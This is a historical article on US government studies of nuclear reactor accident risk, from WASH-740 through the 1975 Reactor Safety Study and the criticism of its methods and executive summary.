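# US government studies of nuclear reactor accident risk, from the Reactor Safety Study to SOARCA

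## Reactor accidents and the first attempts to estimate their risk, 1950 to 1971

Since 1972 US nuclear regulators have commissioned a series of studies that estimate how often a power reactor might melt down and how many people the escaping radioactivity would kill. National laboratories, above all Sandia National Laboratories in New Mexico, did all or part of the work on most of them. The main ones are the Reactor Safety Study (1975), NUREG-1150 (1990) and the State-of-the-Art Reactor Consequence Analyses, or SOARCA (2012). A study of the Vogtle plant in Georgia followed. The studies use probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), in which analysts list the sequences of failures that could end in an accident, then estimate how likely each one is and what harm it would do. The government had wanted such estimates for some twenty years before this method was developed, but could not get any it trusted.

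### How a reactor core melts

A nuclear power plant boils water to drive a turbine with the steam. The heat comes from fission, the splitting of uranium atoms in the fuel, and in nearly all US plants ordinary water carries it away from the core. These plants use one of two designs. In a pressurized water reactor, high pressure keeps the water in the core liquid, and that water heats a second loop, which boils to make the steam. In a boiling water reactor, the water boils in the reactor vessel and the steam goes straight to the turbine.

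In an emergency shutdown, called a scram, control rods slide into the core within seconds and stop fission by absorbing the neutrons that sustain it. Cooling the core afterwards is harder, because the radioactive fragments of the split atoms, called fission products, keep giving off heat as they decay. *Containing the Atom*, Walker's (1992) history of reactor regulation in the 1960s, puts this decay heat at no more than about 7 percent of the reactor's heat output before shutdown. For a large reactor that produces 3,000 megawatts of heat, that is up to about 200 megawatts. The decay heat falls quickly at first, but the core still needs cooling long after shutdown.

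Engineers worried most about an accident that would begin with a broken pipe. Water escapes from the core (a loss-of-coolant accident), the emergency core cooling system fails to replace it, and the fuel heats up. The zirconium tubes around the fuel can react with steam, which adds more heat and releases hydrogen, which can burn or explode. Eventually the fuel melts and slumps to the bottom of the reactor vessel.

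Several barriers separate the fission products from the public. The fuel pellets and their metal tubes hold most of the material in normal operation. The fuel sits inside a steel reactor vessel connected to piping, and the containment, a building of steel and concrete, encloses the vessel and piping. Boiling water reactors also have a pool of water that condenses escaping steam to keep down the pressure in the containment.

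### Frequency, consequence and the three levels

Risk in this field combines how often an accident happens with how much harm it does. Analysts give the frequency per reactor-year, which is one reactor operating for one year. An accident that kills 10 people once in 1,000 reactor-years and one that kills 10,000 people once in a million reactor-years both average one death per hundred reactor-years, though few people would think them equally bad.

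A full PRA has three stages. In Level 1, analysts estimate the core damage frequency, which is the expected number of accidents per reactor-year that badly damage the fuel (called core melt probability in older studies). In Level 2, they assess whether the containment holds and, if it fails, estimate the source term, which is the amount, chemical form and timing of the radioactive release. In Level 3, they track that material off the site and estimate the harm to people and land.

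The studies count early and latent deaths separately. Early fatalities come from acute radiation injury, within about a year of the accident. Latent cancer fatalities come years or decades later, and since nobody can tell them apart from deaths from ordinary cancers, analysts estimate their number from the radiation dose. Most use the linear no-threshold model, which assumes that cancer risk is proportional to dose, however small the dose. The two totals can differ enormously for the same accident, so a death toll means little unless readers know which kind of death it counts.

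### The agencies and the laboratories

Congress set up the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) in 1946, mainly to build nuclear weapons. In 1954 it told the AEC to also promote commercial nuclear power and protect the public from its hazards. Walker and Wellock (2010), in *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009*, write that these duties proved incompatible inside a single agency. Congress supervised the AEC through its powerful Joint Committee on Atomic Energy. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of part-time outside experts, reviewed each application to build a reactor. Congress later abolished the AEC, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over regulation in January 1975.

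The AEC did little of its own research. It owned national laboratories and paid contractors to run them. For example, a consortium of nine universities ran Brookhaven, on Long Island. The Department of Energy now owns the laboratories, which work for the NRC under agreement.

### Regulation without a number

The AEC's safety advisers wanted accident probabilities as early as 1950. They were worried about the reactors at Hanford, in Washington state, which made plutonium for bombs, and noted that showing a disaster had only a one-in-a-million chance would dispel their concern. General Electric, which ran Hanford, tried to estimate accident probabilities but failed because it lacked operating experience and computing power. The NRC's historian, Wellock (2021), traces in *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* how the one-in-a-million figure continued to influence regulators until the mid-1970s,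 although nobody had derived it.

The AEC instead used the design basis accident. Regulators and applicants agreed on a set of severe but "credible" accidents, and the applicant had to show, using pessimistic assumptions, that the plant would survive them without harming the public. Engineers call this approach deterministic because the analysis assumes the accident happens and covers only whether the plant can withstand it. The approach was based on defense in depth, the practice of putting several independent barriers in the way of a release of radioactive material.

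Reactor licensing relied on deciding which accidents were "credible", a judgment about probability with no figure attached. In the 1950s, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards approved the containment of the Dresden plant in Illinois because the building would hold the "maximum credible accident postulated by the applicant", as the committee wrote in its letter *Dresden Nuclear Power Station*. In a later answer to questions, the committee distinguished this from the maximum conceivable accident, in which the containment also fails. It wrote that it would regard any plant where such an accident was credible as unacceptable.

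### WASH-740 and its unpublished update

Manufacturers and utilities would not build reactors unless someone else would pay for a catastrophe, and private insurers would cover no more than $60 million per plant. Congress was considering adding $500 million of government insurance, so the Joint Committee asked the AEC how likely a major accident was and what its consequences would be. The AEC assigned the study to Brookhaven. The resulting AEC report, *Theoretical Possibilities and Consequences of Major Accidents in Large Nuclear Power Plants* (1957), is usually called by its report number, WASH-740.

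Brookhaven's scientists took a reactor with a heat output of 500 megawatts and assumed, in their worst case, that a large share of its radioactivity escaped in very unfavorable conditions. They calculated up to 3,400 deaths, 43,000 injuries and $7 billion in property damage. These were conditional consequences, meaning the harm expected if a given release happens. For the probability, they had only expert opinions, which Walker reports ranged from one in 100,000 to one in a billion per reactor-year. The AEC conceded that "no one knows now or will ever know the exact magnitude" of this probability. Congress passed the insurance law, the Price-Anderson Act, with little debate, though the worst-case property damage was more than twelve times the total cover.

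The public remembered the estimated deaths but not the qualifications attached to them. Time magazine later judged that the example had probably turned more people against nuclear power than any other argument. In 1964 Chet Holifield of the Joint Committee asked, almost in passing, for an update. So some AEC officials hoped for lower figures, since reactors now had seven more years of experience and new safety systems.

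Reactors had also grown, so the Brookhaven team, under the engineer Kenneth Downes, now assumed a plant of 1,000 electrical megawatts, five to ten times the size of the 1957 example. They assumed a melted core, failed safeguards and a large hole in the containment, and gave no credit for unproven safety systems. One estimate was 45,000 deaths. Property damage came to $17 billion, and serious contamination could cover an area the size of Pennsylvania. Stanley Szawlewicz of the AEC's reactor development division proposed instead studying "reasonable accidents that are still considered incredible by most standards," but his proposal was not adopted.

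The AEC also hoped that a low probability would put these consequences in perspective. Its regulators hired the Planning Research Corporation, whose analysts looked at 1,500 reactor-years of operation and concluded, with 95 percent confidence, that the chance of a catastrophe was at most one in 500 per reactor-year. This was an upper bound, and the analysts believed the true figure was lower, though later accounts often repeat it as an estimate. The same bound can also be calculated from the absence of catastrophes in the record. At a rate of one per 500 reactor-years, 1,500 reactor-years would bring three on average, and the chance of seeing none would be e⁻³, or about 5 percent. The bound mostly reflected how short the record was. Lowering it to one in a million by the same reasoning would take about three million reactor-years without a catastrophe.

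A second estimate combined expert judgment, failure data and diagrams of plant systems, and put the probability of an accident between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻¹⁶ a year. Wellock points out that even the highest figure in that range means roughly one accident in a reactor that had been running since the age of the dinosaurs. One in 500 and 10⁻¹⁶ differ by a factor of twenty trillion, and the regulatory staff considered the estimates useless.

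The AEC needed a frightening worst case to justify renewing Price-Anderson, but it feared what opponents would do with one. Commissioner John Palfrey told his colleagues that they were treating the risk as small enough to impose on city populations but too large for the manufacturers to bear, and that withholding the Brookhaven work would make this look worse. He lost the argument and went along with the decision. In a two-page letter in June 1965, the AEC told the Joint Committee, without giving figures, that major accidents were even less likely than the 1957 study had suggested but that the damage could be "substantially more". The AEC released the Brookhaven drafts only in 1973, under threat of a lawsuit. Walker, whose history the NRC sponsored, calls the suppression understandable, probably inevitable, and "inept as well as ill-advised".

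### The China syndrome

Regulators could still say that a meltdown, however unlikely, would stay inside the containment building, but that assurance weakened in 1965 and 1966. In *Reactor Pressure Vessels* (1965), a letter to the AEC's chairman, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards observed that containment was designed on the assumption that a sudden rupture of the reactor vessel was "incredible". The committee agreed that the probability was very low but asked designers to start providing for such a rupture.

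Utilities then applied to build two large new reactors, a third unit at Dresden and a second at Indian Point, north of New York City. Larger cores give off more decay heat, and manufacturers had not enlarged containment buildings in proportion. Committee members saw that a molten core might melt through the vessel and the concrete floor into the ground. This became known as the "China syndrome," after a joke that the core was heading for China. A melted core might also break the containment by causing a steam or hydrogen explosion.

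In response, General Electric proposed making emergency cooling so redundant that the core would not melt, and judging safety by probabilities. Its engineers also argued that the AEC's list of design basis accidents missed small mishaps that could grow into large ones, and the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island showed they were right. Clifford Beck, the AEC regulator who had overseen the WASH-740 update, replied that the company undervalued independent lines of defense of different kinds. Nobody had tested emergency cooling in a realistic accident, which weakened General Electric's case. In 1967, an AEC task force under William Ergen of Oak Ridge National Laboratory declared existing systems adequate. Six of its twelve members came from industry. Ergen and a minority of the members thought many of the conclusions were "judgments rather than solid fact".

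The AEC still largely took the industry's side. A 1965 draft of its design criteria had required the containment to hold even if emergency cooling failed completely, but the 1967 draft required only a "substantial margin". Alvin Weinberg, the director of Oak Ridge, saw that this made the probability of an accident much more important. When the containment could hold any accident, the worst consequence was zero, so the probability hardly mattered. Now regulators had to argue that a disaster was possible but too improbable to worry about, and they had no defensible figure for its probability.

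An accident in October 1966 showed one reason such a figure would be hard to produce. Part of the fuel melted in the Fermi reactor near Detroit, a small experimental reactor cooled by liquid sodium, after two pieces of zirconium broke loose and blocked the coolant. Engineers had installed the pieces to disperse molten fuel in an accident, but the construction drawings did not show them, so an analyst working from the drawings could not have anticipated this sequence of events.

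### Disputes over failure to shut down

In 1969 E. P. Epler, a consultant to the Advisory Committee, raised the possibility of a different accident, in which a reactor fails to shut down after an ordinary upset. The industry calls this an anticipated transient without scram. Upsets such as a loss of the water supply to the steam system happen at a plant about once a year, and the control rods are supposed to shut the reactor down. Epler estimated that these shutdowns, called scrams, fail about once in 1,000 attempts. With 1,000 reactors, roughly the number planners then imagined, there would be about one such failure a year.

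General Electric put the probability of a failure to scram at 2.4 × 10⁻¹⁵, about one in 400 trillion. Probabilities that small come from multiplying the failure rates of separate devices. For example, if five devices each fail once in 1,000 tries, and fail independently, the chance that all five fail together is 10⁻¹⁵. But a fire or a manufacturing fault can disable all five at once, so their failures are not independent and the calculation is invalid. This is called a common-cause failure, and Epler had allowed for it. A shared defect had already disabled the shutdown relays at a reactor in West Germany. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Anticipated Transient Without Scram* lists failures to scram at the Kahl plant in Germany in 1963 and at Hanford's N reactor in 1970. Stephen Hanauer, a technical adviser at the AEC, called General Electric's figure "nonsense". Experts in three countries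 put the probability between one in 100 and one in 10,000, a range that two real failures within a decade made much more believable than General Electric's figure.

The quarrel led the AEC staff to write down an informal target for the first time. The chance of a major accident should be no more than one in a million, and the chance of any single sequence of events causing one should be no more than one in ten million. Wellock notes that checking whether a plant met this target would take generations of operating experience.

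### Farmer's curve and Starr's question

If analysts could not estimate the probability of an accident from experience, they would have to calculate it from the failure rates of the plant's parts, for which data existed. They could do this with the fault tree, which Bell Labs developed for the missile program in 1962. A fault tree is a diagram that starts with a system failure and traces it back to the component faults and human errors that could cause it. Nuclear engineers adopted the method but used it mainly to compare designs. Hanauer objected to going further because nobody could be sure of having considered every way to fail, the model might not match real accidents, and data on failure rates were too sparse.

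In 1967 the British nuclear expert F. R. Farmer proposed judging reactor safety by the whole range of possible accidents instead of the design basis accident. He plotted the probability of each accident against how much it would release of iodine-131, a radioactive form of iodine for which international health standards existed. He then drew a line across the graph and treated only the accidents below it as acceptable. Farmer believed that people mind one large accident more than many small ones with the same total harm, so he bent the line to require even lower probabilities for the largest releases.

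In 1969 Chauncey Starr, dean of engineering at the University of California, Los Angeles, used accident and disease records to compare the risks and benefits of many technologies. He wanted to answer the question "How safe is safe enough?" By his figures, nuclear power was safer than almost anything else. Starr was hardly neutral, since he had been president of the reactor company Atomics International. He also compared well-recorded deaths from ordinary accidents with a nuclear risk that nobody had yet been able to calculate. Researchers who later took up his question found that public distrust of experts made it much harder to agree on what was safe enough than he had supposed.

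Starr's kind of comparison appealed to the AEC, which was finding it harder to avoid the subject. Senator Mike Gravel of Alaska asked for the unpublished update. The AEC refused, but promised a new study, this time with probabilities. Early in 1971 it assigned about $200,000 and a few staff members to the study, but they were busy with license applications and made no progress. The new Environmental Protection Agency was asking why the AEC left the worst accidents out of its environmental reviews. The AEC's reason was that their probability was 10⁻⁸, a figure based on judgment. That year a federal appeals court, in the Calvert Cliffs case, ordered the AEC to consider a wider range of hazards in those reviews. In December the Joint Committee's staff pressed the regulators to make progress on the study, and three months later the AEC interviewed an outsider for the job, Norman Rasmussen of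 the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

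## The Reactor Safety Study, 1972 to 1975

### Why the AEC went ahead

The AEC wanted an outsider because its own credibility was poor. In January 1972 it had opened hearings on emergency core cooling, and opponents accused it of stifling a staff witness who disagreed with its position. Even members of the Joint Committee were interested in breaking up the agency. Other congressional committees were also challenging the Joint Committee's control of nuclear matters. Saul Levine, an AEC official on loan to the Joint Committee's staff, had suggested that the committee regain the initiative by requesting a study of accident probabilities and consequences. Levine later ran that study.

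Stephen Hanauer met Rasmussen in March 1972 to plan the study. Rasmussen proposed building fault trees for a whole plant and adding up the results by computer, which nobody had done before. Hanauer was persuaded but uneasy. According to Wellock, he wondered, "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?" Rasmussen warned him that the result would be imprecise, and Hanauer accepted that the team might have to "learn by trying". The alternative was to calculate consequences without probabilities, which would only repeat what WASH-740 had done.

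The agency's leaders disagreed about what they expected from the study. R. E. Hollingsworth, the general manager, thought the new report would, in a staff member's words, "bury WASH-740". The chairman, the economist James Schlesinger, expected it to show that reactors were designed far more cautiously than necessary. Commissioner James Ramey remembered the failed 1965 update of WASH-740 and did not want Rasmussen to study consequences until he had convincing probabilities. Ramey once said he would oppose the study if it showed the loss of a single life. For a while the commission went along with him and described the project as a study of probabilities with an "exploration of implications". Ramey also saw the study's publicity value and added a section comparing reactor risks with the risks people accept every day.

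By the spring of 1973 the AEC knew that it would have to release the 1965 drafts, with their estimate of 45,000 deaths, and the Environmental Protection Agency was working on its own risk study. At a meeting in late May, Rasmussen roughly estimated that a core melt with serious health consequences had a probability of one in a million, and that the worst case, with 1,400 early deaths, would occur once in 10 billion years. Ramey gave way. Wellock calls the estimate more judgment than method, because Rasmussen had not yet done much fault-tree work. In September Rasmussen told the Joint Committee that he expected results "fairly favorable" to nuclear power. The AEC also began to state in its environmental reviews that the study would deal with the worst accidents, which gave the agency a public stake in the results well before the team had calculated them.

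### The team

Rasmussen was a part-time consultant who reported directly to the commissioners. Levine, the staff director, ran the project day to day. The work lasted three years, involved 60 people plus consultants, took 70 person-years and cost about $4 million, according to the final report, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975).

Laboratories did only part of the work on the Reactor Safety Study. Most of the team worked at AEC headquarters, and about ten were AEC employees, several on loan from the regulatory staff. Specialists also came from Boeing, which had experience with fault trees from the missile program, from the contractor Aerojet Nuclear, and from the Livermore, Oak Ridge and Hanford laboratories. Sandia supplied people for failure data, fault trees and consequence modeling, but it did not lead the project as it did many later ones. Other groups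 worked under contract from their own offices. For example, two Battelle laboratories studied molten fuel and the escape of radioactivity, and Brookhaven, which had produced WASH-740, advised on health effects.

The team published a draft in August 1974 and received about 90 letters of comment. By the time the final version came out in October 1975, the NRC had replaced the AEC as its sponsor. The report is also known by its number, WASH-1400.

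### Event trees

The analysts modeled Unit 1 at Surry in Virginia, a pressurized water reactor, and Unit 2 at Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania, a boiling water reactor. They chose these units because each was the largest of its type about to start up.

The team first listed the initiating events, the mishaps that could begin an accident. Some were leaks of coolant, which the team sorted by size. It estimated that a break wider than six inches would occur once in 10,000 reactor-years, and a hole between half an inch and two inches once in 1,000. The rest were transients, upsets that require the reactor to shut down, such as a loss of power from the grid. Plants had about ten shutdowns a year each.

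For each initiating event, the team drew an event tree, a diagram that branches on whether each safety system works. In the report's simplified example, a large pipe breaks, and the outcome depends on electric power, emergency cooling, the systems that remove radioactivity from the air inside the containment, and the containment itself. Each can succeed or fail, which gives 2⁴ = 16 possible sequences. Many of these are physically meaningless. If electric power fails, for example, none of the other systems can run, so the tree needs no further branches. Removing such cases leaves seven sequences. The probability of each is the frequency of the pipe break multiplied by the probability of each failure along the path, given what has already gone wrong.

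Pruning the event trees made the project feasible. The trees for Surry contained about 130,000 conceivable accident sequences, which the analysts cut to about 650 by physical reasoning. They then grouped sequences that would release similar amounts of radioactivity and dropped those too improbable to affect their group's total, which left 78. As a check, they treated double and triple failures in the discarded sequences as single failures, and the totals still did not change appreciably. In 51 of the 78 sequences, the failure of one safety system or a single event was enough to turn the initial mishap into a core melt, so the analysts had to look for causes shared between systems in only the other 27.

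### Fault trees and failure data

An event tree needs a failure probability for every system on it, but most of these systems had failed too rarely to provide one. The team therefore calculated the probabilities with fault trees. Safety equipment needs alternating current to drive it and direct current to control it, so losing either one disables it. Fault trees show this with an OR gate, where analysts add the probabilities. If each supply fails once in 1,000 demands, one or the other fails about twice in 1,000. The alternating current can come from the grid or the plant's diesel generators, so it is lost only if both fail. An AND gate represents this, and analysts multiply the probabilities there, provided that the failures are independent. They keep breaking down failures in this way until they reach parts with failure records, such as valves, pumps and switches.

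Reactors had run for too few years to supply most of these records, so the team borrowed failure rates from coal and oil plants, chemical works and other industries. The highest plausible rate for a component was usually 10 or 100 times the lowest, and in a few cases 1,000 times. To account for this uncertainty, the analysts used the Monte Carlo method, in which a computer repeatedly draws a random value for each rate from its range and calculates the result. The spread of the results shows how uncertain the answer is. Data on human error were even sparser, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission acknowledges that these figures involved some subjectivity.

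For two systems, the team could compare its calculated failure probabilities with operating experience, and the two sets of figures agreed to within about a factor of two. This is good evidence for the method when applied to a single system, but it doesn't test the probability of a whole accident, which also depends on whether the analysts found the right accident sequences.

### Two pumps and a common cause

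Common-cause failures had discredited the earlier estimates. Suppose a plant has two identical emergency pumps, either of which can cool the core, and each fails once in 100 demands. If the failures are independent, the probability that both pumps fail together is 1/100 × 1/100, or one in 10,000. But a single cause can disable both pumps, such as a technician leaving a valve closed on each. If whatever stops one pump always stops the other, the probability that both fail is one in 100, the same as for one pump.

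The true value usually lies between these bounds, but the analysts often had no data to locate it. They could then take the geometric mean, the square root of the product of the two bounds. For the pumps, this is √(10⁻⁴ × 10⁻²) = 10⁻³, or one failure in 1,000 demands.

The team used this rule to estimate earthquake damage. It assumed that an earthquake of the size the plant was designed for had a one in 1,000 chance of disabling one safety system. The probability of two systems failing together would then be 10⁻⁶ if they were independent and 10⁻³ if they were completely dependent. The team chose 3 × 10⁻⁵, with an error factor of 30 in each direction, which reaches both bounds. It argued that neither extreme was likely and that it had nothing more precise. The rule is a convention for choosing a middle value between two bounds and uses no data on shared failures.

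The team did not rely on this rule alone. Where it could identify a specific shared cause, it put that cause into the trees, and the event trees caught the most important ones. An example is the loss of power at Surry. The plant lost power from the grid about once in five years, or 0.2 times per reactor-year. It then depended on a backup system to feed water to the loop that carries heat away from the reactor. With grid power available this backup failed about four times in 100,000 demands. Without grid power it failed about 15 times in 100,000, largely because some of its pumps needed a diesel generator that Surry's two units shared, and the generator could serve only one of them. Operators failed to restore grid power within about an hour in one case out of five. The frequency of a core melt by this route was therefore

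0.2 × 0.00015 × 0.2 = 6 × 10⁻⁶ per reactor-year.

In about half of these cases, power would still be out after three hours, so the systems that protect the containment would not work either. The containment would then burst from excess pressure about 60 percent of the time, causing a large release about twice in a million reactor-years. Engineers call the loss of both grid power and the plant's own emergency alternating current a station blackout.

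### From melted core to casualties

The team next estimated how much radioactivity each accident would release. It ran 38 representative cases for Surry through a computer program that tracked radioactive material from the molten fuel to the outside air, allowing for what sprays, filters and surfaces would capture. It then sorted all the accident sequences into nine release categories for the pressurized water reactor and five for the boiling water reactor.

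The categories differ widely in how much radioactivity escapes. In the most likely core melt at Surry, the fuel melts through the containment floor, the soil traps most of the radioactivity, and about 0.002 percent of the core's iodine escapes to the air. If the containment bursts early and the sprays have failed, about 70 percent escapes. The study estimated that a core melt was about half as likely at Peach Bottom as at Surry, but Peach Bottom's containment was much smaller, and gases from the melting core would usually rupture it. The most likely category there releases about 10 percent of the iodine.

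To estimate the harm to people, the team combined the releases with weather records from six typical sites and census data for the 68 sites where the first 100 reactors were built or planned. The team's computer program, CRAC, assumed that people downwind within about 25 miles would evacuate. The team calculated health effects for 140,000 combinations of release, weather and exposed population.

The Reactor Safety Study assumed that the size of the release, the weather and the number of people downwind were independent and multiplied their probabilities, which is why the worst cases look so unlikely. The largest release follows somewhat fewer than one in ten core melts. The worst weather occurs less than a tenth of the time, and the wind blows toward one of the most crowded areas less than 1 percent of the time. All three coincide in fewer than one in 10,000 core melts.

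### Results

The team put the core melt probability at one in 20,000 per reactor-year, with an upper bound about six times higher. For the 100 reactors the United States expected to have by about 1980, that meant one chance in 200 each year, or roughly one in seven over 30 years. The table shows the harm the Nuclear Regulatory Commission reported at decreasing probabilities. Each column is a separate calculation, so a row does not describe a single accident.

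| Chance per reactor-year of at least this much harm | Early deaths | Latent cancer deaths per year | Property damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20,000 | fewer than 1 | fewer than 1 | under $100 million |
| 1 in 1 million | fewer than 1 | 170 | $0.9 billion |
| 1 in 10 million | 110 | 460 | $3 billion |
| 1 in 100 million | 900 | 860 | $8 billion |
| 1 in 1 billion | 3,300 | 1,500 | $14 billion |

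The Reactor Safety Study estimated the probability of an accident with 1,000 or more early deaths at about one in 100 million per reactor-year. The largest case, with 3,300 early deaths, had a probability of about one in a billion. The team gave an error factor of five in either direction for the probabilities and four for the number of early deaths. The largest case could therefore cause about 800 to 13,000 early deaths, and the probability of 1,000 or more could be anywhere from one in 500 million to one in 20 million.

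The figures in the cancer column are deaths per year. The team expected these deaths to occur from about 10 to 40 years after the accident, so the total is about 30 times the figure shown. The largest accident would cause about 45,000 cancer deaths, and the one-in-a-million accident, which would kill almost nobody at first, would cause about 5,000. The error factors were wider for cancer deaths, from a sixth to three times the estimate. The team's health advisers regarded the linear no-threshold model as an upper limit, so the analysts assumed that small doses received slowly do less harm than the model predicts. They compared the results with the roughly 17,000 ordinary cancer deaths expected each year among the 10 million people exposed. Even the largest accident would add only about 9 percent to that number, probably too little to detect in the statistics.

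Operating experience was too limited to test the core melt figure. Civilian and military power reactors had run for almost 2,000 reactor-years without an accident that harmed the public, from which the team inferred that such accidents occurred less than once in 1,000 reactor-years. The team argued that the true frequency was probably much lower, because small accidents are usually more common than large ones and plants of this type had not yet had even small ones. But a record of that length would look the same whether the true frequency was one in 20,000 or several times higher.

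### Which accidents mattered

The draft estimated the probability of a core melt at one in 17,000. It found that a core melt was much more likely than the experts had supposed, but usually much less harmful. Wellock writes that the results surprised even Rasmussen, and that the new estimate ended regulators' attachment to the figure of one in a million.

The sources of the risk were also unexpected. Regulators had concentrated on sudden breaks in large pipes, but at Surry such breaks accounted for only about 5 percent of the core melt probability. Holes between half an inch and two inches wide contributed the most, about a third. Emergency cooling was hardly more reliable for small leaks than for large ones, and small leaks were ten times as frequent. At Peach Bottom, transients accounted for nearly all of the risk. The system that removes decay heat would fail only about 1.6 times in a million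 shutdowns, but with ten shutdowns a year this meant a core melt about every 60,000 reactor-years. Failures to shut the reactor down after a transient added roughly half as much again to the core melt frequency.

Human error appeared throughout the study's fault trees. After a pipe break at Surry, for example, operators had to realign valves by hand so that the pumps could reuse the water collecting on the containment floor, and their mistakes accounted for most of that system's failure probability. Human error, testing and maintenance were important in about half of the systems the team examined. Testing and maintenance mattered because they could leave equipment out of service when an emergency occurred.

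The Reactor Safety Study identified an accident sequence at Surry involving two valves in a row that separated the reactor's cooling water, at 2,250 pounds per square inch, from emergency piping built for 600. If both valves failed, the piping would burst outside the containment, disabling part of the emergency cooling and giving the radioactivity a direct path to the open air. One valve could fail without anyone noticing, so the plant might run for a long time with only the second one holding. The team put the probability of the sequence at four in a million per reactor-year. This was less than a tenth of the total probability of a core melt, but about half the probability of a release in the second-largest category. Testing each valve monthly would cut the probability of the sequence by a factor of about 20.

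The analysts gave external events very little weight. They estimated that earthquakes would melt a core about once in 10 million reactor-years, and considered tornadoes, floods and aircraft crashes negligible because designers had allowed for them. But when they checked, they found that engineers had not fully carried out the earthquake requirements in some areas. They left sabotage out of the figures because they knew of no convincing way to estimate its probability. They had also judged fires unimportant before a large fire in March 1975 burned through electrical cables at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama. From a quick assessment of that fire, they estimated a core melt probability of about one in 100,000 per reactor-year, some 20 percent of the total from all other causes. They concluded that their judgment still held because the addition fell within their margin of error, but conceded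 that a calculation based on one fire might not apply widely.

### The executive summary

Most people who read any of the study read its 12-page executive summary, which grew out of the comparisons Ramey had asked for. It opens with charts that plot how often various disasters happen against how many people they kill. The curve for 100 reactors lies far below those for fires, explosions, dam failures, air crashes, hurricanes and earthquakes, and close to the one for meteorites. According to the text, other kinds of accident are about 10,000 times more likely than reactors to kill large numbers of people. The summary gives the chance that one of 100 reactors would kill 1,000 or more people as one in a million a year, the same as for a meteorite striking a US population center. A third chart makes a similar comparison for property damage and shows a gap of about a factor of 1,000.

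The team calculated the meteorite risk by dividing a Sandia researcher's 1968 estimate of the worldwide risk by 16, since the United States has about 6 percent of the earth's land. The curves for air crashes and fires started from recorded events, although the team extended them to disasters larger than any on record. Critics soon attacked the study for comparing such different kinds of numbers.

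A table compares an individual's yearly risk of death from different causes: one in 4,000 from motor vehicles, one in 100,000 from air travel, one in 2 million from lightning, and one in 5 billion from reactors. The team calculated the reactor figure by dividing the average number of early deaths expected from 100 reactors, 0.003 a year, by the 15 million people living within 25 miles of a plant.

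Neither the charts nor the one-in-5-billion figure includes cancer deaths. According to a footnote in the summary, the charts count only deaths soon after an accident because comparable data on delayed deaths did not exist for other hazards. The full report gives an average of 0.07 cancer deaths a year from 100 reactors. This rate again lasts about 30 years, so each year of operation would cause roughly two deaths on average. That is far fewer than the 115,000 accidental deaths in the country each year, but about 700 times the number of early deaths used in the comparison.

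The Nuclear Regulatory Commission left it to "a broader segment of society" to decide what risk was acceptable, and warned the industry and its own staff against rushing to use the new methods for design and licensing. It also wrote that if the risks were as small as the team had calculated, changing reactor designs to remove the main contributors to the risk might be unnecessary and could even be self-defeating.

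## Reviews of the study and the NRC's partial withdrawal, 1974 to 1979

The draft of August 1974 drew about 1,800 pages of comments from reactor manufacturers, government agencies, environmental groups and private citizens. The team replied in *Analysis of Comments on the Draft WASH-1400 Report* (NRC, 1975), an appendix to the final report. The team revised its estimates of the harm to people considerably but hardly changed the accident probabilities, which some critics thought were too low and others too high. After a year of study, an outside panel concluded in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues, 1978) that it could not tell which critics were right.

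### Comments on the draft

A study group of the American Physical Society published its findings on reactor safety in the summer of 1975. The group thought event trees and fault trees could help compare the strengths and weaknesses of reactor systems. But its members, who had experience with very low probabilities, had no confidence in the absolute values the study team had calculated. The Union of Concerned Scientists, which reviewed the draft with the Sierra Club, took much the same view and called it technically unsound to use such figures as proof of safety.

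The team replied that its results depended less on fault trees than the physicists supposed. It calculated the probability of a disaster by multiplying the chances of an initial mishap, a safety system failure, a containment failure, bad weather and a large population downwind. In an accident with a probability of one in a billion, the safety systems accounted for a factor of only about 100 and the containment for a factor of 10. The other factors came mostly from records. This was a fair answer to anyone who suspected that the estimate was like General Electric's figure of one in 400 trillion. But multiplying the factors gives the right probability only if the analysts have allowed for every link between them and found all the important accidents. Later reviewers doubted that the team had done either.

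Critics had more success challenging the estimates of harm. The physicists asked the team to redo its consequence calculations with the corrections in their report. The Union of Concerned Scientists and the Sierra Club argued that the draft understated deaths and acute illnesses by a factor of 16, so that an accident listed as killing 2,300 people would kill about 37,000. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) also thought the estimated health effects of large releases were too low.

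In response, the team built a new consequence model. The estimated average number of latent cancers rose about sevenfold, mainly because the draft had used the wrong figure for how fast weathering removes radioactive cesium. The area needing decontamination grew fivefold, and the area people would have to leave grew tenfold. The largest accident in the final report was estimated to cause 3,300 early deaths, far fewer than 37,000. The NRC maintained that none of these changes affected the draft's basic conclusion that reactor risks were relatively small.

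The EPA also found that the draft underestimated the chance that a boiling water reactor would fail to shut down, perhaps by enough to double the overall risk. The team partly agreed. If the control rods fail, operators can inject a liquid that absorbs neutrons. The draft put the chance that operators would fail to start the injection at 3 percent, and the final report raised it to 10 percent. This roughly tripled the estimated probability of such accidents, though the team said it made little difference to the total.

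The AEC's own regulatory staff thought the study was too pessimistic. They believed its figures for core melt probability, many initiating events and some system failures were "substantially higher than reality". The study team replied that it had tried to avoid optimistic assumptions where data were sparse, and that its error ranges were probably wide enough to include more realistic values.

### What the executive summary left out

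The EPA objected mainly to the comparisons with other hazards. It thought they would lead an average reader to conclude that the risk was acceptable, and it said that leaving latent deaths out of comparisons of fatalities was inaccurate. The team replied that it had made no judgment about acceptability and lacked comparable data on latent deaths from other hazards. It added uncertainties to the comparison charts but did not label the deaths as early ones, although several reviewers had asked it to. Lewis and colleagues called this an "egregious" failure to respond.

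The omission mattered because, by the study's own figures, the one-in-a-million accident barely shows up on a chart of early deaths but would cause 170 latent cancer deaths a year, or 5,100 over 30 years.

Omitting cancer deaths also made deadly accidents seem less likely. According to the summary, the chance that an accident at any of 100 reactors would kill 1,000 or more people was one in a million a year. But the accident with 5,100 cancer deaths has a probability of one in a million a year for each reactor, or one in 10,000 a year for 100 reactors. If cancer deaths count, accidents that kill at least 1,000 people are therefore at least 100 times as likely as the summary suggested.

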